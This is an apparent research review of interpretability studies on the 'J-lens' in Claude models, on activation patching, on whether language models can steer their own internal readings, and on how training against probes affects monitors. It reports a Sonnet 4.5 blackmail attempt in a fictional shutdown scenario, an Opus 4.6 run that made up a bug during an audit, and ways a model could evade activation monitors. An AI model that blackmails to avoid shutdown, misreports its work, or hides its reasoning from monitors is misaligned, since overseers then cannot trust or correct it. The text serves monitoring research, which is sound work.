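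The line-length experiment closes this gap because its swap covered every position. Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at about the right column without any numbers in its J-lens readings. Gurnee and colleagues swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, and the line break stayed where it was. When they asked for the length of a line in the same text, the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across eleven passages.

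The two questions serve as a check on the method. If the swap had changed neither the line break nor the answers, the J-lens vectors for numbers might have been wrong. But the swap did change the answers, so the vectors carry the count that the model reports. The count that determines where to break the line must be somewhere else or in another form.

A failed swap is hard to interpret without such a check. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and asked several questions about each. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. The country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases and the number swaps in none of 48. Swaps failed more often for concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens beforehand. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words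 don't match.

Some failures also occur because the J-lens only has vectors for single tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model said "Russian", and replacing the J-lens vector for the first piece of "Tchaikovsky" with the one for the first piece of "Beethoven" didn't change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then built vectors for whole words by averaging activations just before the model would say the word and correcting for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Swapping these vectors changed the answer to "German". Some of what the J-lens leaves in the remainder may therefore be easy for the model to put into words, and a better lens would move it into the monitored component.

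### Removing the strongest words

The experiments so far change one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest contents of the J-space, whichever concepts they represented, to see how much of the model's ability depends on it. At each position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and set the activation's projection onto each to zero. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt internal reasoning and not just stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

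Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary text, it changed the next-token prediction far less than it did on the two-hop questions.

The researchers then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation barely lowered its scores on five: multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, it scored well below an unablated Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-hop reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, once with written working and once without. Ablation reduced performance much less when the model could write out the steps, presumably because it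 no longer had to hold them in the J-space.

On trivia questions, the model without the J-space could still recognise the right fact among four options, but it often failed to produce one unaided. Anthropic's summary for general readers therefore oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the things the model does without the J-space. Whether a task needs the J-space seems to depend on the form of the answer as well as the knowledge involved, and Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance which tasks will need it.

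Good performance after the ablation doesn't prove that a task makes no use of the J-space, either. The method removes ten vectors, while around 25 are typically active. In his part of Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda adds that J-lens vectors are noisy estimates of the directions the model uses, so removing one probably removes only a fraction of the concept. His group saw something similar in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, such as puns. Removing them had little effect, but pushing the activations in the opposite direction at several positions at once made the model miss more puns and other wordplay.

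Another ablation tested whether a model can avoid saying a word without representing it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that hinted at a concept, such as France, and asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either that concept or another of the same kind. On 63 such items, they removed the J-lens vector for the hinted concept from the early part of the J-space's range. The model could still name the concept when asked, but it said the word about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The model seems to need the word in its J-space to avoid saying it, which helps a monitor because the lens can then show the word being withheld.

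The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an email assistant, in which it discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. When they removed the J-lens directions for words like "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This suggests that the model had held back partly because it recognised the test, and that this recognition was in the monitored component. Nanda cautions that the ablation might just stop the model from writing certain words, which could change its behaviour because what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

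### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

A change of answer may not reveal how the model normally works, though these experiments assume that it does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that exchanging part of an activation can make a model behave exactly as if a feature had changed, by switching on a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

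The paper's smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and multiplies it by the weights (0, 2, 1) to get x back. The output comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is zero. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

An experimenter can patch a run with x = 1 by copying in the value from a run with x = 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two coordinates. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the harmless variation in the first coordinate to make the second nonzero. No input could have produced (3, 2, 1), so it isn't a reachable state. An experimenter who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this diagonal carries x.

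Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". Then they used gradient descent to search the layer 8 MLP block for one direction that would encode the order of the two names. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although replacing the block's entire activation removed none. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that activation have no effect on the block's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

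A direction they found in the residual stream by the same method did much better. It removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and it still removed 127.5% after the same trimming. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

They also suggest that the block might contain two sets of directions that both carry the feature and normally cancel out, so that patching one set stops them from cancelling. This would be the cancellation described in the previous section. They doubt that this is the general explanation, since nearly every MLP layer between two components that share a feature would have to contain such a pair.

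In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, so a representation that the model uses will usually overlap with the ignored directions. Trimming away that overlap may weaken a good patch. They illustrate this with the third coordinate of the toy network, which carries x. After trimming, its direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

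The general point is sound, but the example depends on leaving the trimmed vector at its reduced length. The patching formula of Makelov and colleagues requires rescaling it to length one, which gives an output of 5, and the third coordinate then passes the test. The misleading diagonal also passes, because both directions have the same trimmed form in a network with a single output. The toy network shows how a patch can mislead, but it is too small to show whether trimming detects misleading patches.

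Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Who is right depends on the claim being tested. The 4.2% is very little support for a claim that a direction controls an answer, but a 46.7% shift in preference from a block that normally contributes nothing is enough to justify a warning that a patch can activate an unused route.

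This problem is less likely to affect the J-lens swaps than the patch in GPT-2. The swaps act on the residual stream, and their directions come from average derivatives over unrelated text rather than from a search for the direction that best changes the answer. The two-hop test also counts only trials in which the new answer ranks first.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether available methods can single out one explanation of a network, notes that tests that alter part of a network assume different concepts occupy separate sets of neurons, which may not hold in real models. J-lens vectors overlap, so swapping "France" for "China" will also disturb related words, and some of the swap's effect may come from those words.

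The evidence for hidden influence rests on the remainder swap, which is more vulnerable. The remainder for France and the J-space part for China each come from averages of ordinary runs, but perhaps no input ever produces the two together. The rise from 6% to 28% could therefore depend on a route through the weights that is normally unused. To rule this out using only activations that real inputs produce, one could look for pairs of inputs that give almost the same J-space part but different remainders at some layer, and check whether the readings diverge later.

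### Replications and objections

Nanda's group repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens built from 25 prompts. In the verbal-report test, swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect in the expected direction. Swaps worked on prompts that mixed languages. The lens detected the unstated concepts on those prompts and on prompts with typos.

The two-hop result was less convincing. Swapping the unstated concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked at least as well, as one would expect if the model never took two steps. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of the directions for "France" and "capital city", so exchanging France for another country would also exchange their capitals. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could manage were too easy to require intermediate steps. In Claude, the two swaps take effect at different depths, which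 is evidence against this shortcut.

Nanda's group couldn't reproduce the poetry or arithmetic results. In the poetry experiment, swapping Claude's planned line ending from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning". The list of experiments the group repeated doesn't include the split into J-space part and remainder, or the clamp. The replication therefore offers some support for the J-lens as a way to find directions that matter, but it doesn't test whether the remainder has any influence.

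Nanda suggested earlier that narrowly used concepts may not have a shared direction. If only one circuit reads the character count, that would explain why swapping the number didn't change the line breaks. Nanda's suggestion also means swapping J-lens vectors will tend to miss information used this narrowly, so repeated successful swaps can't show that little happens outside the J-space.

Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, raises another objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He argues that because the J-lens is built to find what the model is disposed to say, it is no discovery that the J-space supports report. Nor is it a discovery that the J-space plays a part in reasoning, since reasoning naturally goes along with being able to report. Hoel is mainly criticizing the comparison with human consciousness, but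 the circularity also affects the swaps. It is most serious for the verbal-report test, which measures a direction's effect on the model's words after choosing the direction for that effect. It is less serious for the two-hop test, because the model never says "spider". And if J-lens vectors did nothing but strongly influence the output, swapping Spanish for French should have disturbed the continuation of the passage, which it didn't.

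Hoel's objection about open-weight models concerns the layers, not the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors at every pair of layers in Sonnet 4.5 and found three sharp blocks, with the J-space carrying its content in the middle one. Hoel cites an early analysis by someone else, apparently using Anthropic's code, in which a range of open models show no such sharp pattern, though he says he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily. Gurnee and colleagues note that the change is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. Nanda's group found somewhat similar but less clean blocks in Qwen, where the middle block seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

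A swap can work whether or not a model has sharp blocks, so this doesn't undermine the figures for Claude, but it does affect how well the method transfers to other models. Gurnee and colleagues used the blocks to decide where the J-space begins and ends, and chose which layers to ablate accordingly. In a model whose bands overlap, an experimenter who ablates or clamps too narrow a range could leave part of the readable content active in neighbouring layers and mistake its effects for those of the remainder.

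## Whether models can change their own readings on request

In the swap experiments, researchers chose the new concept, built its vector and inserted it. A model that steers its own readings would have to make such a change itself, and the simplest test is to ask it to.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what is now the standard task. The prompt tells the model to copy a sentence word for word and either to think about an unrelated word or not to think about it. The copied text is the same in both cases, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompt. Lindsey measured how closely the activations aligned with a direction that represents the unrelated word, and found that the alignment depended on the instruction.

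Gurnee and colleagues repeated the task with the J-lens and found "orange" at the top of the list while Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting. The model could also calculate while copying. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the reading in the middle of the word "crookedly" went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" in later layers and then to "seven". In the last few layers, the reading switched to the rest of "crookedly", and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

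The researchers varied the wording to see how much of this was due to the instruction. They counted a trial as positive if the target reached the top of the J-lens list at any layer and any copied token, so a brief appearance was enough. The results for concepts and sums were roughly as follows.

| What the prompt does | Example | How often the target tops the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the target | – | Almost never |
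| Names it without an instruction | – | In most trials |
| Asks the model to focus on it | "concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than after a mention |
| Forbids the thought | "do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |
| Calls it irrelevant | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Much less often than after a mention, but more than never |

Telling a model to focus on a concept changes the reading little compared with just mentioning the concept. Telling it not to think about the concept has almost no effect, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. Telling it that the concept is irrelevant lowers the reading on every model tested, which is the clearest sign of control in this experiment. This may not take any special ability, though, because a model would ordinarily draw less on a concept after reading that it is irrelevant,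 whereas "do not think about X" makes X the subject of the instruction.

Control also depends on how hard the side task is. When the prompt asked the models to keep count of the characters in each line, between 14% and 56% of the number readings on Opus 4.5 were correct, depending on the phrasing. Two side tasks can also interfere with each other. When the tasks were to hold a concept and a sum in mind, the two appeared at the same token 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance, and the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of responses instead of 95%. When the tasks were to hold two concepts in mind, citrus fruits and farm animals, the two appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict.

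Failed attempts to suppress a concept can add other words to a model's readings. Gurnee and colleagues told a post-trained model and its base model not to think about 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly every time, the concept reached the top five readings at some point in the sentence they were copying. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared when the prompt asked the models to think about the concept.

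The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction itself. Because suppression almost always failed, these trials can't show which explanation is right. Testing this would require trials in which suppression succeeded, to see whether "damn" disappears. Under either explanation, someone watching the readings would have had a hint that the model was trying to keep something out of them.

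### Imagining that the code is Python

In the copying task, the concept is unrelated to the text. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction can change how a model represents the text itself. They showed the model a piece of JavaScript, told it to imagine that the code was Python, and took two readings at the code tokens. The first was the J-lens score for "python". The second came from a linear probe built from the difference between average activations on real examples with and without the property. They removed the part of the probe that 25 J-lens vectors could account for. They ran the same test for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each.

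The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence written in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

Some of the rise in the J-lens score may come from the word "Python" in the instruction rather than from imagining. The baseline had no such instruction, and mentioning a word is often enough to put it into the J-lens. The probe result doesn't have this problem. The instruction apparently didn't make the model process JavaScript as though it were Python.

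If "python" appears in the J-lens's list, it could come from Python code, an instruction to imagine Python, or the word's appearance in the prompt. If it doesn't appear, the code could still be Python. A probe restricted to the part of the activations outside the J-space follows the text more faithfully and is harder to move by instruction. An ordinary probe reads some of both parts, so an instruction would probably move it a little, by an amount that depends on how much of the probe's direction lies in the J-space, but the experiment didn't test this.

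This gives little reassurance about deception. Whether code is Python is a fact about the text, which an instruction can't change. The deception probe described at the start, however, learned to tell two instructions apart, so by construction instructions can change its reading.

In this experiment, the readable part of the model's activity changed, but the unread direction the researchers checked did not. This also doesn't fit the simplest account of steering, in which a model changes its unread activity and the reading changes as a result. Other unread directions may well have changed, since something had to carry the instruction to the code tokens, but the researchers didn't check them.

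### Neurofeedback

A researcher can ask a model to think about citrus fruits, but many directions in the residual stream have no name, so testing whether a model can move its activations along one of them requires another way of asking. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain activity. In a neurofeedback experiment, they measure the activity, convert it to a signal such as the size of a circle on a screen, and ask the person to make the circle grow without explaining what determines its size. People can learn to do this, in some experiments even when the signal comes from a single neuron.

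Li Ji-An, Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the procedure to language models. They took sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable actions and averaged the model's activations at one layer over the tokens of each sentence. They then scored each sentence with a weighted sum of its averaged activations, using the target direction as the weights, as in a linear probe. They labelled a sentence 1 if its score was above the median and 0 if it was below. In the prompt, they showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences, told it that the labels reflected activity in its "brain", and asked it to imitate one of the two labels in its next reply.

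One of the target directions came from a classifier that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The others were principal components, ranging from the 1st to the 512th. Principal components are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The experiments used four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 7 billion.

There were two versions of the task. In explicit control, the model writes its own sentence. In implicit control, the researchers put a randomly chosen sentence into the reply, so that the model can't raise the score through its choice of words. In both, they measured the effect as

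d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s

where ā₁ and ā₀ are the average scores when the prompt asks for label 1 and label 0, and s is the standard deviation within the two groups. A d of 1 means that the request moved the average score by one standard deviation.

The models could move their scores in both versions, but by much less when they didn't choose the words, and hardly at all in the early layers. On the morality direction, the effect increased with depth and model size, and was larger in Llama than in Qwen. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed the score beyond the values seen without the task. The shift built up gradually over the layers before the target layer, then levelled off, and in most cases dropped sharply at the last layer.

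To check whether the models moved the requested direction more than others, Li Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target component by the average effect on all 512 components. On average, this ratio was above 1 for targets up to the 32nd component and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They conclude that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small part of a stream with thousands. If so, a typical probe direction would lie mostly outside that space, but a probe for something as meaningful as morality may not be typical.

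### Does the model need access to its own activations?

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can score high in the explicit version by using only the prompt, without knowing anything about its activations. Suppose the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating them. A model that notices this can get a high score by writing another sentence about helping people, and so could anyone who read the prompt.

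They argue that the implicit version has the same weakness. The model has seen the examples and is presumably about to write something kind. The researchers then force a different sentence on it, but its activations on those words may still reflect its plan to write something kind.

The results fit this objection. The models had most control over directions with a clear meaning or a large variance, and these are probably also the directions whose labels a reader could most easily guess from the sentences. We might expect a model with real access to its activations to control at least some of the obscure directions too.

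Aoki and colleagues want a target quantity to which the model has privileged access, a term from the philosophy of mind for the way you know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. They require that an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably recover the quantity, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it. An earlier dispute shows why the first condition matters. A model had correctly reported its sampling temperature, which sets how randomly it chooses words, but other researchers found that it was judging by style. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, it reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model could guess just as well from the same text.

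The objection is a serious problem for the claim that models have something like metacognition. It matters less to someone running a monitor, because the reading changes regardless of whether the model sensed the direction or guessed it, and it is easy to guess what a deception probe is meant to detect. Even if planning explains the implicit results, they still show that the same words can get different scores depending on what the model was preparing to say.

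But that last result is hard to apply to ordinary runs, where nobody replaces the model's planned sentence with a forced one. If the model plans to write something kind, it will, and the text and the activations will agree.

### Repeating one sentence for a score

Aoki and colleagues therefore redesigned the experiment so that the text doesn't reveal what the model is being scored on. The prompt asks the model to maximise a score and to reply only with one given sentence. After each of 50 turns, the model sees a score between 0 and 100. In one condition the score is the probability, in per cent, that a probe assigns to a label such as "positive sentiment". In another it is 100 minus that number, and in a third it is random. If the model can control its activations, the probe's output should end up higher when the score rewards the label than when it rewards the opposite.

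They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models on sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, at five depths. They read the probe and also asked the model at each turn, outside the feedback loop, which label the sentence deserved. This gave 120 comparisons, half on the probe and half on the model's own judgement. The difference was statistically significant in the right direction in 45 comparisons, 24 of them on the probe. More than half of the 45 were on sentiment, and 19 came from Qwen3-8B. All the effects were below half a standard deviation or the equivalent for proportions.

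On its own, 24 out of 60 would be far more than chance. But in around ten of the other probe comparisons, the one-sided p-value was above 0.99, so the score had clearly moved in the wrong direction. The feedback evidently changes the activations, but not reliably in the instructed direction.

The experiment could also give a positive result even if the model had no control over its readings. The sentiment readings rose over the session in all three conditions, including the random one, so a model in the first condition would see its marks improve and a model in the second would see them get worse. Good marks might make the whole conversation more positive and bad marks more negative, which would open a gap between the conditions. This might be why sentiment did so much better than truth, but we can't tell from this experiment.

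Explaining the scoring rule doesn't seem to have helped. When the prompt said that the score came from a probe on the model's activations, 38 comparisons were significant, compared with 45 without the explanation. Aoki and colleagues say that success at this task would be good evidence of access, but that a model might have the ability and still fail.

### Separating the writer from the subject

A model that could have succeeded by guessing may have succeeded some other way. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) measured how much guessing contributes by dividing the task between two models. A "writer" composes the sentences and a "subject" processes them. The writer receives a score based on the subject's activations and tries to raise or lower it.

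When one model plays both parts, it can use what it learns from the scores and also whatever access it has to its own activations. A different writer has only the scores. So if access helps, models should do better with their own activations than with those of others. Writers differ in skill, however, and some subjects are easier to move than others. Baldelli and colleagues allow for this with the formula

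effect(W, S) ≈ m + a_W + b_S

where m is the average effect over all pairs of different models, a_W is the skill of the writer W, and b_S is how easily the readings of the subject S move, whoever writes. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, a certain model is 8 points better than average as a writer, and its readings are 2 points easier to move. The formula predicts 15 points when it writes for itself, and only an effect above 15 would suggest that it makes use of its own activations.

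They used five models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, in all 25 pairings, and 42 scores. Six of the scores were probes for sentiment, morality or truth. The other 36 were meant to be hard to guess from the text. Examples include random directions among the lower-ranked principal components and how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. Each score was scaled so that 100 points cover nearly the whole range that ordinary sentences produce.

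After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models had moved theirs by no more than a point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicts. Even with these obscure targets, a capable writer could work out from the numbers which sentences to produce. This fairly directly supports Aoki and colleagues' suspicion, at least where the model writes its own sentences.

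If a model changes how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it, the comparison can't detect the change, because the formula counts it as part of b_S. To detect such changes, Baldelli and colleagues went back to a fixed sentence, inserting it as the reply at every turn. They tested ten models for 30 turns, asking them in some sessions to maximise the score and in others to minimise it. They subtracted the result with random scores from each result to remove drift unrelated to the feedback, then took the difference between the results for the two instructions.

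Three of the ten models moved their scores in the requested direction. The gap in scores between the two instructions was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, it stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted, whether or not the prompt explained the score. In Gemma, it appeared only near the end, and at the last turn it was visible only when the prompt explained the score.

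This is the best evidence so far that some models can move a reading without choosing the words and without being able to guess the target. The effect of good and bad marks is a less likely explanation here than in the earlier study, because most of the 42 targets have nothing to do with mood and such effects should largely average out. The random scores are still an imperfect comparison because, unlike random ones, real scores are similar from turn to turn. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that this difference affects the results differently under the two instructions.

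The two fixed-sentence studies don't really contradict each other. Aoki and colleagues tested none of the three models that showed an effect, and Qwen3-32B, which was in both studies, showed little control in either. The effects are also tiny. Two points out of 100 is less than a tenth of what Gemma achieved when it could write its own sentences. When the targets were probes for safety-related concepts, no model learned to lower the average score on request, and one raised it slightly.

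How the displayed score affects the activations is unknown. The score enters as text, and a later repetition of the sentence produces activations shifted slightly the right way along a direction that was never described to the model. The change almost certainly passes through activity outside that direction, as it would with any probe that tracks something complicated. Finding the route would require running these sessions with parts of the activation clamped.

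### How much control, and of what kind

The target of a real monitor is often easy to guess, so how well models follow an open request also matters. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) presents the Activation Controllability Benchmark, which applies Lindsey's copying task to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. It combines 50 sentences with 10 everyday concepts, such as bread, and excludes trials in which the model copies the sentence badly.

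For each concept, the researchers ask the model to talk about it, record the activation just before the answer, and subtract the average for 99 unrelated words. The reading is the projection of the activation onto this direction, averaged over the copied tokens. They express each effect as

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

where the standard deviation is taken across sentences. The measures cover the direction of the change (up or down), its strength, its timing, its spread over different types of word and its position in the network.

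Models can easily raise a reading on request. At the best layer, d′ for "think about X" was above 5 in 20 of the 25 models and reached 16 in one. These values aren't comparable to the much smaller ones from the neurofeedback studies, because here the prompt names the concept, and the reading hardly varies when the concept isn't named. Lowering a reading is harder. With "do not think about X", most models' readings ended up close to their level when the prompt didn't mention the concept, and even the best result, from Gemma 4 31B, was only 1.45 standard deviations below that level.

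The copying task with the J-lens didn't show how much of the rise came from merely mentioning the concept. Here "think about X" and "do not think about X" both name the concept but give very different readings, so the mention alone can't explain them. The test of strength is even more convincing. The prompt asks the model to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, so only a digit changes. In most models the reading rose with the digit, and in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B the readings followed the order of the digits almost perfectly.

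Models have less precise control over timing. When asked, they can concentrate a concept at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, and they do best at the end. When the prompt asked them to think about a concept only at a particular layer, none could, with d′ between about −0.04 and 0.05. Control showed up mainly in the deeper half of the network, whichever layer the prompt named. This is expected, since a layer can't affect the ones before it, and nothing in ordinary training would teach a model how its layers are numbered.

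Kowalski and colleagues combine the six measures into a score from 0 for no control to 1 for full control. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. The formula penalises a zero on any one measure, so a model with full marks on everything except layer targeting and pushing a reading below its baseline would get only about 0.59. The top model is therefore close to the limit for a model that can raise, grade and time a reading but do little else.

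That top model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In most families newer models scored lower, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were near the bottom. Training doesn't simply remove control, since the score rose during ordinary training in the two Olmo models for which the researchers had earlier checkpoints. Newer models may have less control, or they may represent a concept in ways that a single direction captures badly. Baldelli and colleagues found their largest fixed-sentence effects in Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, but Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.136 on this benchmark, about fourth from the bottom. Following an open instruction about bread therefore appears to be a different ability from responding to an unexplained number.

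Copying a sentence takes little effort, so a model might have capacity to spare for the side task. To test this, the researchers had Gemma 3 27B solve polynomial problems of increasing difficulty while thinking about a concept. As its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, the instruction's effect shrank, and on the hardest problems it was no longer clearly above zero. The side task didn't make the model's answers worse, so this one model met the condition that activation control should not harm performance on the main task.

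In the same copying task, four kinds of monitor, including the J-lens, mostly failed to show a concept that the prompt had told the model not to think about. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that forbidding a thought made almost no difference in Claude. The two studies used different models and different counting rules. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as present if it appeared even once, at any layer and any token.

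The benchmark doesn't show which part of the activation the models control. Its concept directions come from the same kind of prompt as the directions that Gurnee and colleagues split into a J-space part and a remainder. In Claude, those directions lay almost entirely outside the J-space. An instruction could change the J-space part, the remainder, or both, and the projection would rise in each case. Splitting the open models' directions the same way and repeating the intensity test on each part would show what the instruction changes.

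### Control without a request

When a model follows an instruction to think about bread, anyone reading the prompt can see the instruction. To change a monitor's reading without being prompted, the model would need some other reason to do it and at least a rough idea of what the monitor responds to. It would also have to make the change while still doing what the monitor is meant to catch.

None of the copying experiments tests that last part, because nothing in the task depends on bread. If a model is told not to think about bread and no monitor detects the concept, the obvious interpretation is that the model isn't thinking about bread. Concealment would require the model to keep using the concept while the reading stayed low. The swap and ablation experiments suggest that this is difficult when the model needs the concept for reasoning and the monitor reads the J-space, because removing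 the concept there tends to spoil the reasoning. It would be easier for routine behaviour that doesn't go through the J-space, but then the J-space would contain little to suppress.

Kowalski and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what models can do, since they didn't train the models or search for better prompts. Baldelli and colleagues regard neurofeedback as a way to estimate an upper limit on the threat, because a model in ordinary use doesn't get 30 attempts or a score after every sentence. Both can be right, because the lower limit is on models' ability and the upper limit is on how they would use it unaided. The upper limit isn't strict, however, because a model might acquire a habit that lowers a certain reading without being able to lower it on request.

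Some evidence shows what readings look like when nobody has asked the model to change them. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens right after the forced choice. In 88% of cases the model still argued for that option, so the reading showed an objection that the text did not. In a separate audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to make one up. "Panic" appeared in the lens as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its own text contained anything suspicious.

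In these cases the models wrote misleading or one-sided text without changing their readings to match. But the researchers chose these audit examples while looking for cases in which the lens reveals something, so they would have been much less likely to include a run in which the model misbehaved and the lens showed nothing unusual.

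## What training does to monitored representations

Training a model on a monitor's output could give the model a habit of lowering the monitor's readings. Developers still have a good reason to do it, because a probe might detect dishonesty that human raters miss, and training on its score could then teach the model to be honest. But penalizing high scores encourages any change that lowers them, including changes that leave the dishonesty in place.

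At best, the model stops misbehaving. It might instead keep misbehaving but change its text so that the probe no longer responds. Or it might write much the same text while its new weights give that text different activations, which the probe scores as harmless. Someone who sees only the score can't tell these outcomes apart, and one training run can produce a mixture.

### Telling the outcomes apart

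A useful trick is to feed the trained model's text back through the original model. Let s₀(y) be the probe's average score when the original model processes the texts y, and s₁(y) the same for the trained model. If y₀ are the texts from before training and y₁ those from after it, the change in the score splits into two parts:

s₁(y₁) − s₀(y₀) = [s₀(y₁) − s₀(y₀)] + [s₁(y₁) − s₀(y₁)]

During training, a monitor's score on misbehaving answers can fall because the text of the answers changes or because the model's activations on the same text change. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, call the second effect representation drift. Suppose misbehaving answers score 0.9 before training and 0.2 after it, and the new answers score 0.7 when the monitor reads the original model's activations on them. Then the new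 wording accounts for 0.2 of the fall and the changed activations for 0.5.

If the probe's score falls because the model's wording changed, the model may have become honest, or it may be telling lies that the probe misses. Independent labels, such as results from tests the model can't tamper with, can distinguish the two. Fitting a new probe from scratch to the trained model's activations also helps. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the information is still in the activations, but along a direction that the old probe doesn't read.

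| Outcome | Independent label | Old probe on the trained model | Old probe on the original model, same text | New probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops | Good | Low | Low | Can still separate good and bad examples |
| The text changes | Bad | Low | Low | May catch what the old probe misses |
| The representation moves | Bad | Low | High | Often still separates good and bad examples |

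Training a new probe for lies requires examples of both lies and honest statements. If the model no longer lies, the lies have to come from text it didn't write, and the probe then shows only that the model represents lies in such text. The result also depends on which examples are used. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, on models after reinforcement learning. New probes fitted to the task still separated hacked code from honest code, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. Someone who refitted only the general probe might wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

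AUROC can also mislead. If training lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may stop going off.

### Direct gradients and rewards

A penalty can enter training in two quite different ways. In the direct version, the developer adds λs(y) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and differentiates it through the activations. For a linear probe with weights w, the penalty contributes

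λ w · ∂h(y)/∂θ

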